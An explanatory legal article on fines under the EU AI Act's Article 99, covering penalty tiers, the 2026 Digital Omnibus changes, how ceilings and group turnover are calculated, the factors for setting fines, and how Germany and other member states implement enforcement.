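# Fines under the EU AI Act: Article 99 and the related penalty rules

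## What does Article 99 do, and since when has it applied?

Article 99 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) sets the maximum fines for breaking the Act and requires every member state to write a national penalty law within those limits. It has applied since 2 August 2025. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and governs the supply and use of AI systems in the EU, with exceptions such as defence, national security and research on systems not yet on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of Article 99 from 27 July 2026, along with many of the dates on which the Act's duties begin.

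### Who and what the Act covers

Most of the Act's duties fall on "operators". A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a company that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer that uses it to sort applicants is a deployer. Operators also include importers, distributors, manufacturers that build AI into their products, and the authorised representatives that non-EU providers appoint in the EU. One firm can hold several roles at once.

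How much an operator has to do depends on the risk. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) describe four classes of AI system:

- **Prohibited practices.** Article 5 bans some uses and supplies of AI outright. Examples are social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database.
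- **High-risk systems.** These are legal if they meet detailed requirements. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan (Annex III of the Act lists these uses). Others are safety components of regulated products, or are such products themselves (Annex I lists the product laws).
- **Systems with transparency duties.** Under Article 50, for instance, providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial.
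- **Everything else.** The Act leaves minimal-risk systems alone, apart from voluntary codes of conduct.

General-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems, have their own rules. A large language model is the usual example. A chatbot is a system that contains such a model, and different articles govern the penalties for systems and models.

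### Three penalty articles

The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99* page sets three tiers of fines. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for breaching a list of other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The higher of the two amounts is the ceiling in each tier, but many smaller firms have lower ceilings.

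The amounts in Article 99 are maximums, and an actual fine may be far lower. Member states decide which authority or court imposes the fines and to what extent public bodies can be fined, and they may add warnings and other non-monetary measures. Leaving these choices to member states is unusual for the AI Act, most of which binds companies directly without requiring national law.

Articles 100 and 101 create separate fining powers at EU level. Under Article 100, the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Jones Day's *EU AI Act First Rules Take Effect on Prohibited AI Systems* (2025).

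In the original design, Article 99 was roughly for fines by national authorities and Article 101 for fines by the Commission. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises certain AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own model. When it fines the operator of such a system, it uses the ceilings in Article 99.

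The figures were negotiated over three years, starting with the Commission's proposal for the Act in 2021. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. European Sources Online dates their informal agreement to 9 December 2023, Parliament's formal approval to 13 March 2024 and the Council's to 21 May. Only the adopted text is binding, so summaries are worth checking against it. For example, EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* page gives 1.5% for supplying incorrect information, but the figure in Article 99(5) is 1%. The Digital Omnibus did not change any of the three pairs of numbers.

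### How the dates moved in 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Under the original schedule, the duties for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products from a year later.

By late 2025 the Commission thought this schedule was at risk because the technical standards meant to help firms comply were late and several member states had not yet named their authorities. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, would have linked the high-risk dates to the availability of standards or other support tools, but the final law has fixed dates. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that the member states' representatives confirmed the compromise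 on 13 May 2026. Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The regulation was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

The timetable now looks like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The general provisions and the original prohibitions begin to apply |
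| 2 August 2025 | The penalties chapter begins to apply, except Article 101; so do the duties of general-purpose model providers and the rules on notified bodies |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force and amends Article 99 |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application; Article 101 and the transparency duties begin to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Two added prohibitions begin to apply, on non-consensual intimate material and on child sexual abuse material |
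| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

The Omnibus also changed Article 99 itself in three places. It reworded the instruction to member states, extended part of the relief for small firms to "small mid-caps" (companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise), and added certain duties to cooperate along the supply chain to the €15 million tier.

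The Omnibus also moved machinery into a group of products for which only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to high-risk AI, and Article 99 is not one of them. The EU's machinery regulation will include the equivalent safety requirements.

### Penalties without duties, and duties without penalties

A stranger to the Act might assume that each duty and its fine start on the same day. Mostly they don't.

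Article 99(4), the €15 million tier, has applied since August 2025 and lists the duties of providers, importers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems. Those duties begin in December 2027 for Annex III uses and in August 2028 for regulated products, so nobody can be fined for breaching them until then. National authorities can currently use this tier for breaches of the transparency duties and of the rules for notified bodies, the organisations that certify high-risk systems.

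Many high-risk systems will stay outside the Act even after those dates, because a system already on the market comes under it only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law), a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

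The duties of general-purpose model providers began on 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which lets the Commission fine them for breaches, did not apply until 2 August 2026. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that providers with models already on the market before August 2025 also have two years' grace.

The €35 million tier applied to the two newest prohibitions from their first day, 2 December 2026, because Article 99(3) covers breaches of Article 5 as a whole. One bans AI that generates or manipulates realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other bans AI that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material. A provider breaches them if the system is intended for this purpose, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards.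 A deployer breaches them only by using a system for that purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts the two as a single ninth prohibition, so some lists have nine entries and others ten. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, notes that the Commission's guidelines from February 2025 do not cover either of them.

### The gap of 2025

The original prohibitions, the most serious rules in the Act, have applied to companies since 2 February 2025, but no penalty provision applied until 2 August 2025. For those six months, a company could break them without risking a fine under the Act.

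The legislators left this gap on purpose. Recital 179 of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 179* page, says that the bans should come early because the risks were unacceptable, and that in the meantime they could "have an effect on other procedures, such as in civil law". Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that people affected by a banned system could, for instance, ask a national court for an injunction, although the Act gives them no express right to damages. So the prohibitions had some force during the gap, though that depended on somebody being willing to sue.

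An employer that ran emotion recognition on its staff from March to June 2025 and then switched it off broke Article 5, but fining it now would almost certainly conflict with Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids a heavier penalty than the one applicable at the time of the offence. An authority could reply that Article 49 is about criminal offences and that these fines are administrative. That seems a weak answer when the fines can reach €35 million or more, and the Digital Omnibus acknowledges, in a recital on the new prohibitions, that penalties under Article 99(1) may be criminal in nature. The fact that the fines had been public since July 2024 doesn't help the authority much either, because the employer could have known that a penalty was coming, but none applied yet.

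If the employer instead kept the system running until October 2025, it was still breaking Article 5 in August, September and October, because the Act does not exempt prohibited systems that were already in use. The penalties chapter applied by then, so a fine for those months would not be retroactive, at least where national law already provided for one.

It is harder to say whether the authority may count the earlier months when it sets the amount. Under Article 99(7), the authority must consider the duration of the infringement, and on a plain reading this infringement began in March. The employer would answer that counting the months before August indirectly punishes it for them. The Act has no transitional rule on this. It would be more cautious for the authority to base the amount on conduct from August onwards and use the earlier months only as evidence of whether the employer acted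 knowingly.

Article 75c, a newer provision, does not settle which months a fine may cover. It gives the AI Office five years to act, and for a continuing infringement that period begins only when the infringement stops. This treats a long-running breach as a single infringement, but the rule only limits how late the AI Office may act. It also does not bind national authorities.

### Did the gap really end in August 2025?

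On paper, the AI Act's prohibitions became enforceable on 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* uses that date, and Paul, Weiss gives the same date for the regulators' powers. There are two reasons to doubt that the prohibitions were enforceable in practice from then.

Article 99 tells member states to make penalty rules, and many were late. Technology's Legal Edge questioned in 2025 whether a regulator could impose the Article 99 fines at all without a supporting national law. A regulator also needs powers to investigate, which the penalties chapter does not supply. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the powers of national market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems against the Act, begin. The law firm Sorainen (2026) likewise wrote that the AI Office and national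 authorities would begin enforcing the prohibitions on that day.

Recital 179 gives some support to the later date, but Article 99(3) provides for no delay, and the text of an article takes precedence over a recital. Under the recital, member states should have their penalty rules working by the regulation's date of application, which it gives as 2 August 2026, and the penalty provisions should "therefore" apply from August 2025. This can be read as giving national parliaments a year to prepare before fining begins.

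About a year after the prohibitions began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement action over them, which is consistent with either reading. The risk of a fine for a company that ran a banned system in, for example, autumn 2025 therefore depends heavily on the country. The authority has a reasonable case if a national penalty law was already in force, but if the law came later, the company can make the same argument about retroactivity as the employer that stopped in June.

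## How large can a fine be, and how is the amount set?

An authority fining an operator under Article 99 first works out the maximum fine, which depends on the rule broken and on the operator's turnover and size. It then weighs ten factors to set an amount up to that maximum. Calculating the maximum is mostly arithmetic, although lawyers can still argue about whose turnover counts.

### What each tier covers

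The €35 million or 7% tier covers breaches of Article 5, the prohibited practices, and nothing else.

The €7.5 million or 1% tier covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to a notified body or national authority "in reply to a request", so false information that a firm volunteers seems to fall outside it. A refusal to answer arguably falls outside it too, because the firm has supplied nothing. But Article 16 requires providers of high-risk systems to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request, so a provider that refuses may face the €15 million ceiling instead.

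The €15 million or 3% tier is a list. In the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it has these entries:

| Who | Article | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | 16 | Meeting the design requirements, quality management, documentation, conformity assessment, registration, correcting faults |
| Authorised representatives | 22 | Keeping the provider's documents available and cooperating with authorities |
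| Importers and distributors | 23, 24 | Checking documents and markings before supplying a system |
| Providers and other operators in a supply chain | 25(2) and (4) | Sharing information and technical access (point (da), added in 2026) |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | 26 | Following the instructions, human oversight, monitoring, keeping logs |
| Notified bodies | 31, 33(1), (3) and (4), 34 | Independence, competence, control of subcontractors, proper assessments |
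| Providers and deployers of certain systems | 50 | Transparency, such as marking AI-generated content |

Point (da) matters when a system gets a new provider, for example when an employer turns a general text-analysis tool into a system for ranking job applicants. The employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and under Article 25(2) the original developer must give the employer documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access. The developer does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its tool into a high-risk system. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools or components to agree in writing on the help that the provider needs.

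The added point (da) refers to "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), may not include a company that only sells a testing tool to the provider. Such a company must sign the agreement, but an authority probably can't fine it under Article 99(4) for refusing.

The list also omits some duties altogether:

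- **AI literacy (Article 4).** Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union's Digital Omnibus softened this duty, and firms do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.
- **Fundamental rights impact assessments (Article 27).** Certain deployers, including public bodies, must assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before they use it. The list goes from Article 26 to Article 31, so any summary that gives the range as "Articles 22 to 27" is wrong.
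- **The right to an explanation (Article 86).** As Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* sets out, people can ask a deployer to explain the role of a high-risk system in a decision that significantly affects them.
- **Reporting serious incidents (Article 73).** This one is only half missing, because the quality management system that Article 16 requires must include a reporting procedure.

A firm does not face a €15 million fine under Article 99(4) solely for never training its staff. National law can still penalise such omissions, and the AI Office can impose fines for them at the €15 million level on the operators it supervises.

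### Working out the ceiling

Let F be the fixed sum, p the percentage and T the firm's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year.

- **Large firms:** ceiling = the higher of F and p × T, in all three tiers.
- **SMEs:** ceiling = the lower of F and p × T, in all three tiers (Article 99(6)).
- **SMCs:** the lower figure in the €15 million and €7.5 million tiers (Article 99(6a)), but the higher figure for prohibited practices.

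An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. An SMC exceeds those limits but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

For large firms, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million in the top two tiers (35 ÷ 0.07 and 15 ÷ 0.03 both equal 500) and €750 million in the lowest. Below those turnovers, the maximum is the fixed sum, so large firms with turnovers of €200 million and €450 million can both be fined up to €35 million for a prohibited practice.

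| Firm | Prohibited practice | Listed duties | Incorrect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME, €4m turnover | €280,000 | €120,000 | €40,000 |
| SMC, €100m turnover | €35m | €3m | €1m |
| Neither, €200m turnover | €35m | €15m | €7.5m |
| Neither, €2bn turnover | €140m | €60m | €20m |

The SMC's figure for a prohibited practice is correct, though it looks out of place. An SME with a turnover of €40 million can be fined at most €2.8 million for a prohibited practice, while an SMC with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to €35 million, which is 35% of its annual turnover. The SMC's turnover is two and a half times the SME's, but its maximum fine is more than twelve times as high. One stated aim of the Omnibus was a smooth transition for firms that outgrow the SME definition, but it kept this jump in the maximum fine for prohibited practices. Presumably the legislators saw less reason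 to be lenient about conduct that the Act bans outright.

On a literal reading, the maximum fine for a start-up with no turnover in the preceding year is zero, because 7% of its turnover is zero. The words "whichever thereof is lower" are specific, while Article 99(1), which an authority could cite in response, is only a general instruction that penalties be effective and dissuasive. Until a court decides otherwise, non-monetary measures look like the safer option against a firm in its first year.

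### Whose turnover?

The percentage applies to the turnover of an "undertaking", a term Article 99 does not define. In EU competition law, it means an economic unit, which may consist of several companies. If it has the same meaning in the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small subsidiary depends on the turnover of its whole group.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has settled this question for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has similar wording on fines. It first did so in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). Deutsche Wohnen, a property company, held about 163,000 flats through subsidiaries, and the Berlin data protection authority had fined it €14.385 million for keeping tenants' data that it no longer needed. The Court held that the competition-law concept of an undertaking is relevant to the amount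 of a fine but not to whether a company is liable. If the company belongs to an undertaking, the maximum fine is a percentage of that undertaking's worldwide turnover.

The second case, ILVA (C-383/23), concerned a Danish furniture chain that had kept the data of at least 35,000 former customers. Prosecutors wanted a fine of DKK 1.5 million (about €201,000, according to activeMind.legal's *Group turnover as a benchmark for GDPR fines*), based partly on the parent group's turnover. The trial court considered only ILVA itself and imposed DKK 100,000. In February 2025 the CJEU confirmed that group turnover determines the maximum fine. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the “undertaking”* stresses that setting the actual fine is a separate step, although the authority must also consider the group's economic capacity when doing so.

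The judgment leaves out two conditions proposed by the Court's Advocate General, the independent adviser who gives an opinion before the Court rules. Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups* explains that the Advocate General would have used group turnover to adjust the actual fine only if the parent had some involvement and the infringement concerned the whole group.

Pingen (2025), in *ECJ*, suggests that ILVA could set a precedent for the AI Act because the sanctions work in a similar way. But the CJEU relied on recital 150 of the GDPR, which expressly refers to the competition-law meaning of "undertaking". The AI Act's equivalent, recital 168, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties* page, contains no such reference and mentions only the "size of the provider". A defendant could also argue that a court should not read a vague term broadly when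 the penalty is this severe.

The Digital Omnibus has weakened that defence. Article 75(1) now refers to providers "forming part of the same undertaking", which makes sense only if an undertaking can contain more than one company. It would be strange for the word to mean only a single company in Article 99. The ceiling is therefore more likely to be based on group turnover, but the CJEU has not yet ruled on this.

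The ceiling can depend heavily on whether the turnover used is the group's or the subsidiary's own. If a subsidiary with a turnover of €30 million, in a group with a turnover of €10 billion, breaks Article 5, its ceiling is €700 million based on group turnover. Based on its own turnover, the ceiling is €35 million, or €2.1 million if the subsidiary also counts as an SME. It probably doesn't, because the SME definition normally adds in the staff and turnover of linked companies.

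Even if a court accepts group turnover, it still has to decide which companies form the undertaking, and McCann FitzGerald notes there is no fixed test for this. Ireland's Data Protection Commission used the turnover of LinkedIn's parent, Microsoft, over LinkedIn's objections when it fined LinkedIn in October 2024. LinkedIn appealed.

### The ten factors, applied to one case

Article 99(7) lists ten factors, (a) to (j), for deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. Some published lists omit factor (c), which covers fines under other laws.

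A hypothetical call-centre company has a turnover of €200 million and is neither an SME nor an SMC. For ten months its software infers from the voices of 600 agents whether they are bored or angry, and the company cuts the bonuses of those who score badly. In the third month its lawyer warns that the AI Act bans emotion recognition at work. The company carries on until an agent complains to the market surveillance authority, then switches the software off within a week. The data protection authority has already fined it €400,000 over the same voice analysis.

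| Factor | In this case | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Nature, gravity and duration, people affected, damage | A banned practice, ten months, 600 people, lost pay | Raises the fine |
| (b) Fines by other market surveillance authorities for the same infringement | None | None |
| (c) Fines by other authorities, under other laws, for the same conduct | €400,000 for data protection breaches | Lowers it |
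| (d) Size, turnover and market share | €200m turnover, modest market share | Keeps it well below €35m |
| (e) Anything else, such as financial gain | €250,000 saved on bonuses | Raises it |
| (f) Cooperation with the authority | Handed over its logs at once | Lowers it |
| (g) Responsibility, given the measures in place | No procedure for checking new software | Raises it |
| (h) How the authority found out | From an agent, not from the company | Raises it, or earns no reduction |
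| (i) Intent or negligence | Careless at first, deliberate after the warning | Raises it |
| (j) Steps to reduce the harm | Repaid the bonuses | Lowers it |

Article 99 doesn't assign weights to the factors or set a starting amount, so two reasonable authorities could reach quite different figures here. Both would probably want a fine well above €250,000, because otherwise the company would have risked little by breaking the rule. The lawyer's warning is probably the most damaging fact, because without it the company could have said it broke the rule by mistake.

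Factor (d) refers to the turnover "of the operator committing the infringement". Clifford Chance's *Advocate General's opinion on administrative fines under the GDPR* (2024) reports the Advocate General's observation in ILVA that the GDPR's rules for setting the actual amount never mention turnover. The AI Act's wording points to the individual company's turnover, even if the group's turnover sets the ceiling. An authority could still argue from ILVA that a fine has to be large enough for the group to notice.

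Factor (i) leaves unclear whether an authority can fine an operator that was not at fault. The CJEU held in Deutsche Wohnen that a fine under the GDPR requires intent or negligence, partly because the GDPR has a factor worded almost exactly like this one. But the Court also relied on the GDPR leaving member states no discretion over the conditions for a fine. Article 99 of the AI Act requires member states to write the penalty rules themselves, so they have some room to argue for strict liability. The wording of factor (i) weighs against that argument because it mentions only intent and negligence.

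### Fines for the same conduct

Factors (b) and (c) require an authority to consider earlier fines, but Article 99 doesn't require it to subtract them, so the call-centre company isn't entitled to a €400,000 reduction.

Beyond these factors, Recital 168 requires member states to respect a stricter rule, known as *ne bis in idem*. Under Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, nobody may be tried or punished twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence. The rule applies once there is a final decision, and it can cover administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal in nature.

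The rule against punishing the same conduct twice is not absolute. In its 2022 bpost judgment, the CJEU accepted that two authorities may punish the same conduct under laws with different aims if the rules make this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and the total penalty is proportionate. The call-centre company could therefore lawfully receive both fines, since the GDPR protects personal data and the AI Act bans the practice itself. Its best argument against receiving both would be that the two authorities did not coordinate.

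The Omnibus recitals address two cases where penalties can overlap. People who use AI to generate child sexual abuse material may break both Article 5 and criminal law, and member states that punish both breaches are required to respect the rule against double punishment. For AI built into very large online platforms, the recitals call on the authorities enforcing the AI Act and the Digital Services Act to take account of each other's final fines, so that the total matches the seriousness of the conduct.

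Companies may face a bigger risk from breaking several of the AI Act's own rules at once. Under Article 83(3) of the GDPR, the total fine for breaches in linked data processing cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious breach. Article 99 has no such cap, so if one recruitment system breaches both the provider duties and the transparency rules, only the general requirement of proportionality stops an authority from adding two €15 million ceilings together.

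### Are the ceilings crushing, or too weak?

On paper the AI Act is harsher than the GDPR, at least for large firms. Its top ceiling is €35 million or 7%, against €20 million or 4%. But authorities have rarely come close to the GDPR's maximums in the well-known cases:

- **Meta.** Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined it €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring European users' data to the United States. Meta's turnover in the preceding year was about $117 billion, so the fine was a little over a quarter of the 4% ceiling.
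- **LinkedIn.** The fine was €310 million. On Microsoft's turnover of about $245 billion, the ceiling was around €9 billion, and the fine was between 3% and 4% of it.
- **Deutsche Wohnen.** Its €14.385 million was below even the fixed sum of €20 million. Four years after the fine, the case was still in court.
- **ILVA.** The prosecutors asked for about 1% of the fixed sum, and the trial court imposed less than a tenth of that.

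These are not a random sample, and AI Act authorities may behave differently. Still, they suggest that the ceiling seldom limits the fine for the largest companies. Raising the ceiling from 7% to 10% would probably change little if authorities kept using a small part of the range.

The complaint that the maximum fines are crushing is strongest for mid-sized firms. For a company with €200 million in annual turnover, a €35 million fine would be 17.5% of that turnover, which could easily be several years' profit. But the fine has to be proportionate, turnover is one of the listed factors, and ILVA suggests that the fine in a routine case can be far below the maximum. A mid-sized firm that breaches Article 5 through carelessness and then cooperates has little reason to expect a fine near €35 million.

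The ceilings may be too weak for small firms, because an authority can fine them no more than the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. Suppose a company with a turnover of €2 million sells an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people. The most it can be fined under Article 99 is €140,000, however many victims there are, and if the app is profitable, the company could treat that as a business expense. The GDPR has no lower ceiling for SMEs, so if the company also breaks that law's basic principles in handling the victims' photographs, a data protection authority could fine it up to €20 million.

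## Who imposes the fines in the member states, and how do national laws differ?

Each member state decides which of its authorities or courts impose fines under Article 99 and what procedure they follow. Many states missed the August 2025 deadline for writing these rules, and several had not proposed a law by June 2026. No national authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 99 yet.

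### What member states have to decide

The amended Article 99(1), published on EUR-Lex, requires member states to lay down penalties and other measures for "any infringement of this Regulation by operators". This covers breaches of duties outside the three tiers of fines, such as AI literacy. States don't have to fine every infringement, because they can also use warnings and non-monetary measures.

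Article 99's other instructions to states, which Eduverse reproduces, are mostly procedural. States must notify the Commission of their rules and any later changes (99(2)), and decide to what extent authorities can fine public bodies (99(8)). Anyone facing a fine must have due process and an effective judicial remedy (99(10)). States report their fines and any related litigation to the Commission every year (99(11)), though the article doesn't require anyone to publish those reports.

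Article 99(9) allows courts to impose the fines, because regulators in some countries cannot fine a company themselves. In Denmark, for example, a prosecutor has to take the case to a criminal court, as happened with the furniture chain ILVA under the GDPR. States can keep such a system if it has "an equivalent effect".

### How many states have a law?

The Act is usually read as requiring member states to have penalty rules by 2 August 2025. *Only a few countries have designated AI Act enforcement authorities* (Cullen International, 2025) tracked 18 countries and found that most had not even named their authorities by September.

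Four of the 21 states surveyed by Cullen International (2026) had a national AI law in force in June 2026: Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia. Ten more had a proposal, and seven had neither. Only Denmark's law was in force by the deadline. It took effect two months before Italy's, according to a table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, although the institute also describes Italy as the first EU country to pass an implementing law.

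Germany and Poland have since passed laws, so the total is at least six. It may be higher, because Cullen left out six member states and some of the bills pending in June may have passed.

Naming an authority is a separate step from writing penalty rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, nine states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority (which approves and monitors notified bodies) by 17 June 2026. Another 12 had partly done so, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. Ireland named 15 market surveillance authorities in 2025, but the bill setting out its penalties was still pending in June 2026.

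The Commission can take a late state to the CJEU, but this is slow. Under the EU treaties, the Court can impose a financial penalty in its first judgment only if a state has failed to notify measures transposing a directive. The AI Act is a regulation, so the Commission would have to win one case and then, if the state did not comply with the judgment, win a second before the Court could impose a penalty.

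### Germany: who can fine whom

Germany's penalty rules are in the KI-MIG, a statute on AI market surveillance and innovation. It is the main part of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, which was published in the federal gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) on 28 July 2026 and took effect the next day.

The default authority is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecoms and energy. Several other bodies supervise and fine within their own fields:

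- BaFin, the financial regulator, covers AI directly connected with the regulated activities of the firms it supervises.
- Existing product regulators cover AI in products such as medical devices.
- The authorities of the Länder, Germany's 16 states, cover AI used by Land public bodies and most AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.
- A separate chamber within the Federal Network Agency covers sensitive systems for law enforcement, migration, justice and elections, unless a Land body uses them.

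A bank could therefore answer to BaFin for its credit-scoring system and to the Federal Network Agency for the software that sorts its job applicants. The data protection authority would have input on both systems.

In Germany, fines follow the Act on Regulatory Offences (OWiG), the general law on administrative fines. The authority issues a fine notice. If the company objects, the case goes to the public prosecutor, who can drop it only with the authority's consent, and then to the criminal division of an ordinary court. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) explains that challenges to orders to correct a system go to the administrative courts instead, so one breach can lead to proceedings in two sets of courts.

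For Article 99 fines, the KI-MIG excludes two rules that normally apply under the OWiG. The first halves the maximum fine for negligence. The second allows a company to be fined only if one of its managers committed an offence, a condition that the CJEU had already rejected for GDPR fines in Deutsche Wohnen. Simmons & Simmons note that German courts have used these rules to reduce fines for companies with effective compliance systems, and that it is unclear how this case law will apply now. Companies can probably still argue that their compliance systems should reduce a fine, because factor (g) in Article 99(7) covers the measures an operator had in place.

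### Which duties Germany added

For the three main tiers, the KI-MIG supplies only the authority and the procedure, and the amounts come directly from Article 99. It then adds fines of up to €50,000 for intentional or negligent breaches of some other duties:

- giving authorities the information, documents and logs they request (Article 21)
- carrying out, updating and reporting a fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27)
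- keeping authorities and other notified bodies informed about certificates (Article 45, which binds notified bodies)
- giving people an explanation of a decision (Article 86).

AI literacy is not on this list, so a German company that never trains its staff faces no fine for that alone. The authority could presumably still order the company to comply, which may be enough to satisfy Article 99(1).

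The Article 21 entry overlaps with the main tiers, which already cover false information and may cover a refusal to answer. A provider accused of either could argue that Germany treats its conduct as a €50,000 offence. This defence is weak for false information, because a national law cannot lower a maximum fine set by an EU regulation. It is stronger for a refusal, because the main tiers may not cover one.

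The €50,000 offences refer to the AI Act "in the version of 13 June 2024", but the Digital Omnibus amended the Act two days before the KI-MIG took effect. If the Omnibus changed a duty behind one of these offences, a company could argue that the German offence covers only the old wording. The KI-MIG's references to Article 99 are undated, so the three main tiers of fines should apply as amended.

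### Public bodies

Germany rules out fines against federal and state public bodies. Once the high-risk duties apply, an authority could fine a private university, but not a state university, for using an exam-scoring system without human oversight. The exemption also greatly weakens the penalty for skipping a fundamental rights impact assessment, since public bodies are among the main deployers that must carry one out.

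Simmons & Simmons question whether Germany may exempt public bodies from fines. Article 99(8) requires states to set rules on "to what extent" authorities may fine public bodies, whereas the equivalent GDPR provision lets states decide "whether and to what extent". The difference suggests that the AI Act allows states to limit these fines but not to abolish them. However, "to what extent" can naturally include "not at all", and a legislator that wanted to require fines against public bodies could easily have said so. Germany's position seems defensible, though the CJEU may eventually have to decide.

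An authority can still take other measures against a public body, but it must first inform that body's supervisor and normally let the supervisor comment. The Federal Network Agency can act against the federal tax administration only with the Finance Ministry's agreement. If the agency and the ministry don't agree within the deadline the agency sets, the ministry takes over the case, even though the tax administration is part of its own field.

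### Too many authorities?

Critics of the German law, the KI-MIG, worry most about its divided responsibilities. Simmons & Simmons point out that two authorities may interpret the same duty differently and that the law has no binding way to settle the disagreement. Under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board can settle such disagreements between data protection authorities with binding decisions. Germany's coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency can only advise and encourage a uniform approach.

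Some of this division comes from the AI Act itself. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that separate authorities may check high-risk systems used by financial institutions or law enforcement. The Netherlands also plans to divide the work, with ten sectoral authorities in a draft law from April 2026, while Cyprus chose just one. Using existing regulators makes sense when expertise is scarce. BaFin, for example, already understands credit scoring. But if a company receives conflicting instructions, someone has to decide between them, and in Germany that may have to be a court.

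The independence of the authorities is also in dispute. The KI-MIG grants "complete independence" only to the special chamber, whose three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Federal Network Agency. Simmons & Simmons add that the AI Act may require an existing authority for these sensitive systems, in which case a newly created chamber might lack a valid legal basis. The government must review the whole structure by late January 2028, less than two months after the first high-risk duties begin, so there will be little enforcement of those duties to review.

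### How other states differ

| State | Status | Who supervises or fines | Notable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | In force since 29 July 2026 | Federal Network Agency, BaFin and others | Extra fines up to €50,000; none for public bodies |
| Denmark | In force since 2 August 2025 | Agency for Digital Government coordinates; courts impose fines | Fines require a prosecution |
| Italy | In force since 10 October 2025 | National Cybersecurity Agency | Prison sentences for some deepfakes |
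| Poland | Mostly in force since 11 August 2026; penalties since late October | A new AI commission (KRiBSI) | Binding opinions and settlements |
| Spain | Bill pending in June 2026 | AI supervisory agency (AESIA) and sectoral authorities | Minimum fines in the 2025 draft |

Italy's Law 132/2025 goes furthest beyond the AI Act's own penalties. Anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading deceptive AI-made images, video or audio of a person without consent faces one to five years in prison. The law left the detailed penalties for breaches of the AI Act to later government decrees, so it did not by itself give Italy a complete set of penalty rules.

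Poland has introduced its law in stages. Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026) reports that most provisions took effect on 11 August and that those on inspections, proceedings and penalties would follow in late October. The new commission, KRiBSI, was due to hold its first meeting by November. Digital Policy Alert's *Poland* (2026) lists the settlement mechanism among the parts starting later.

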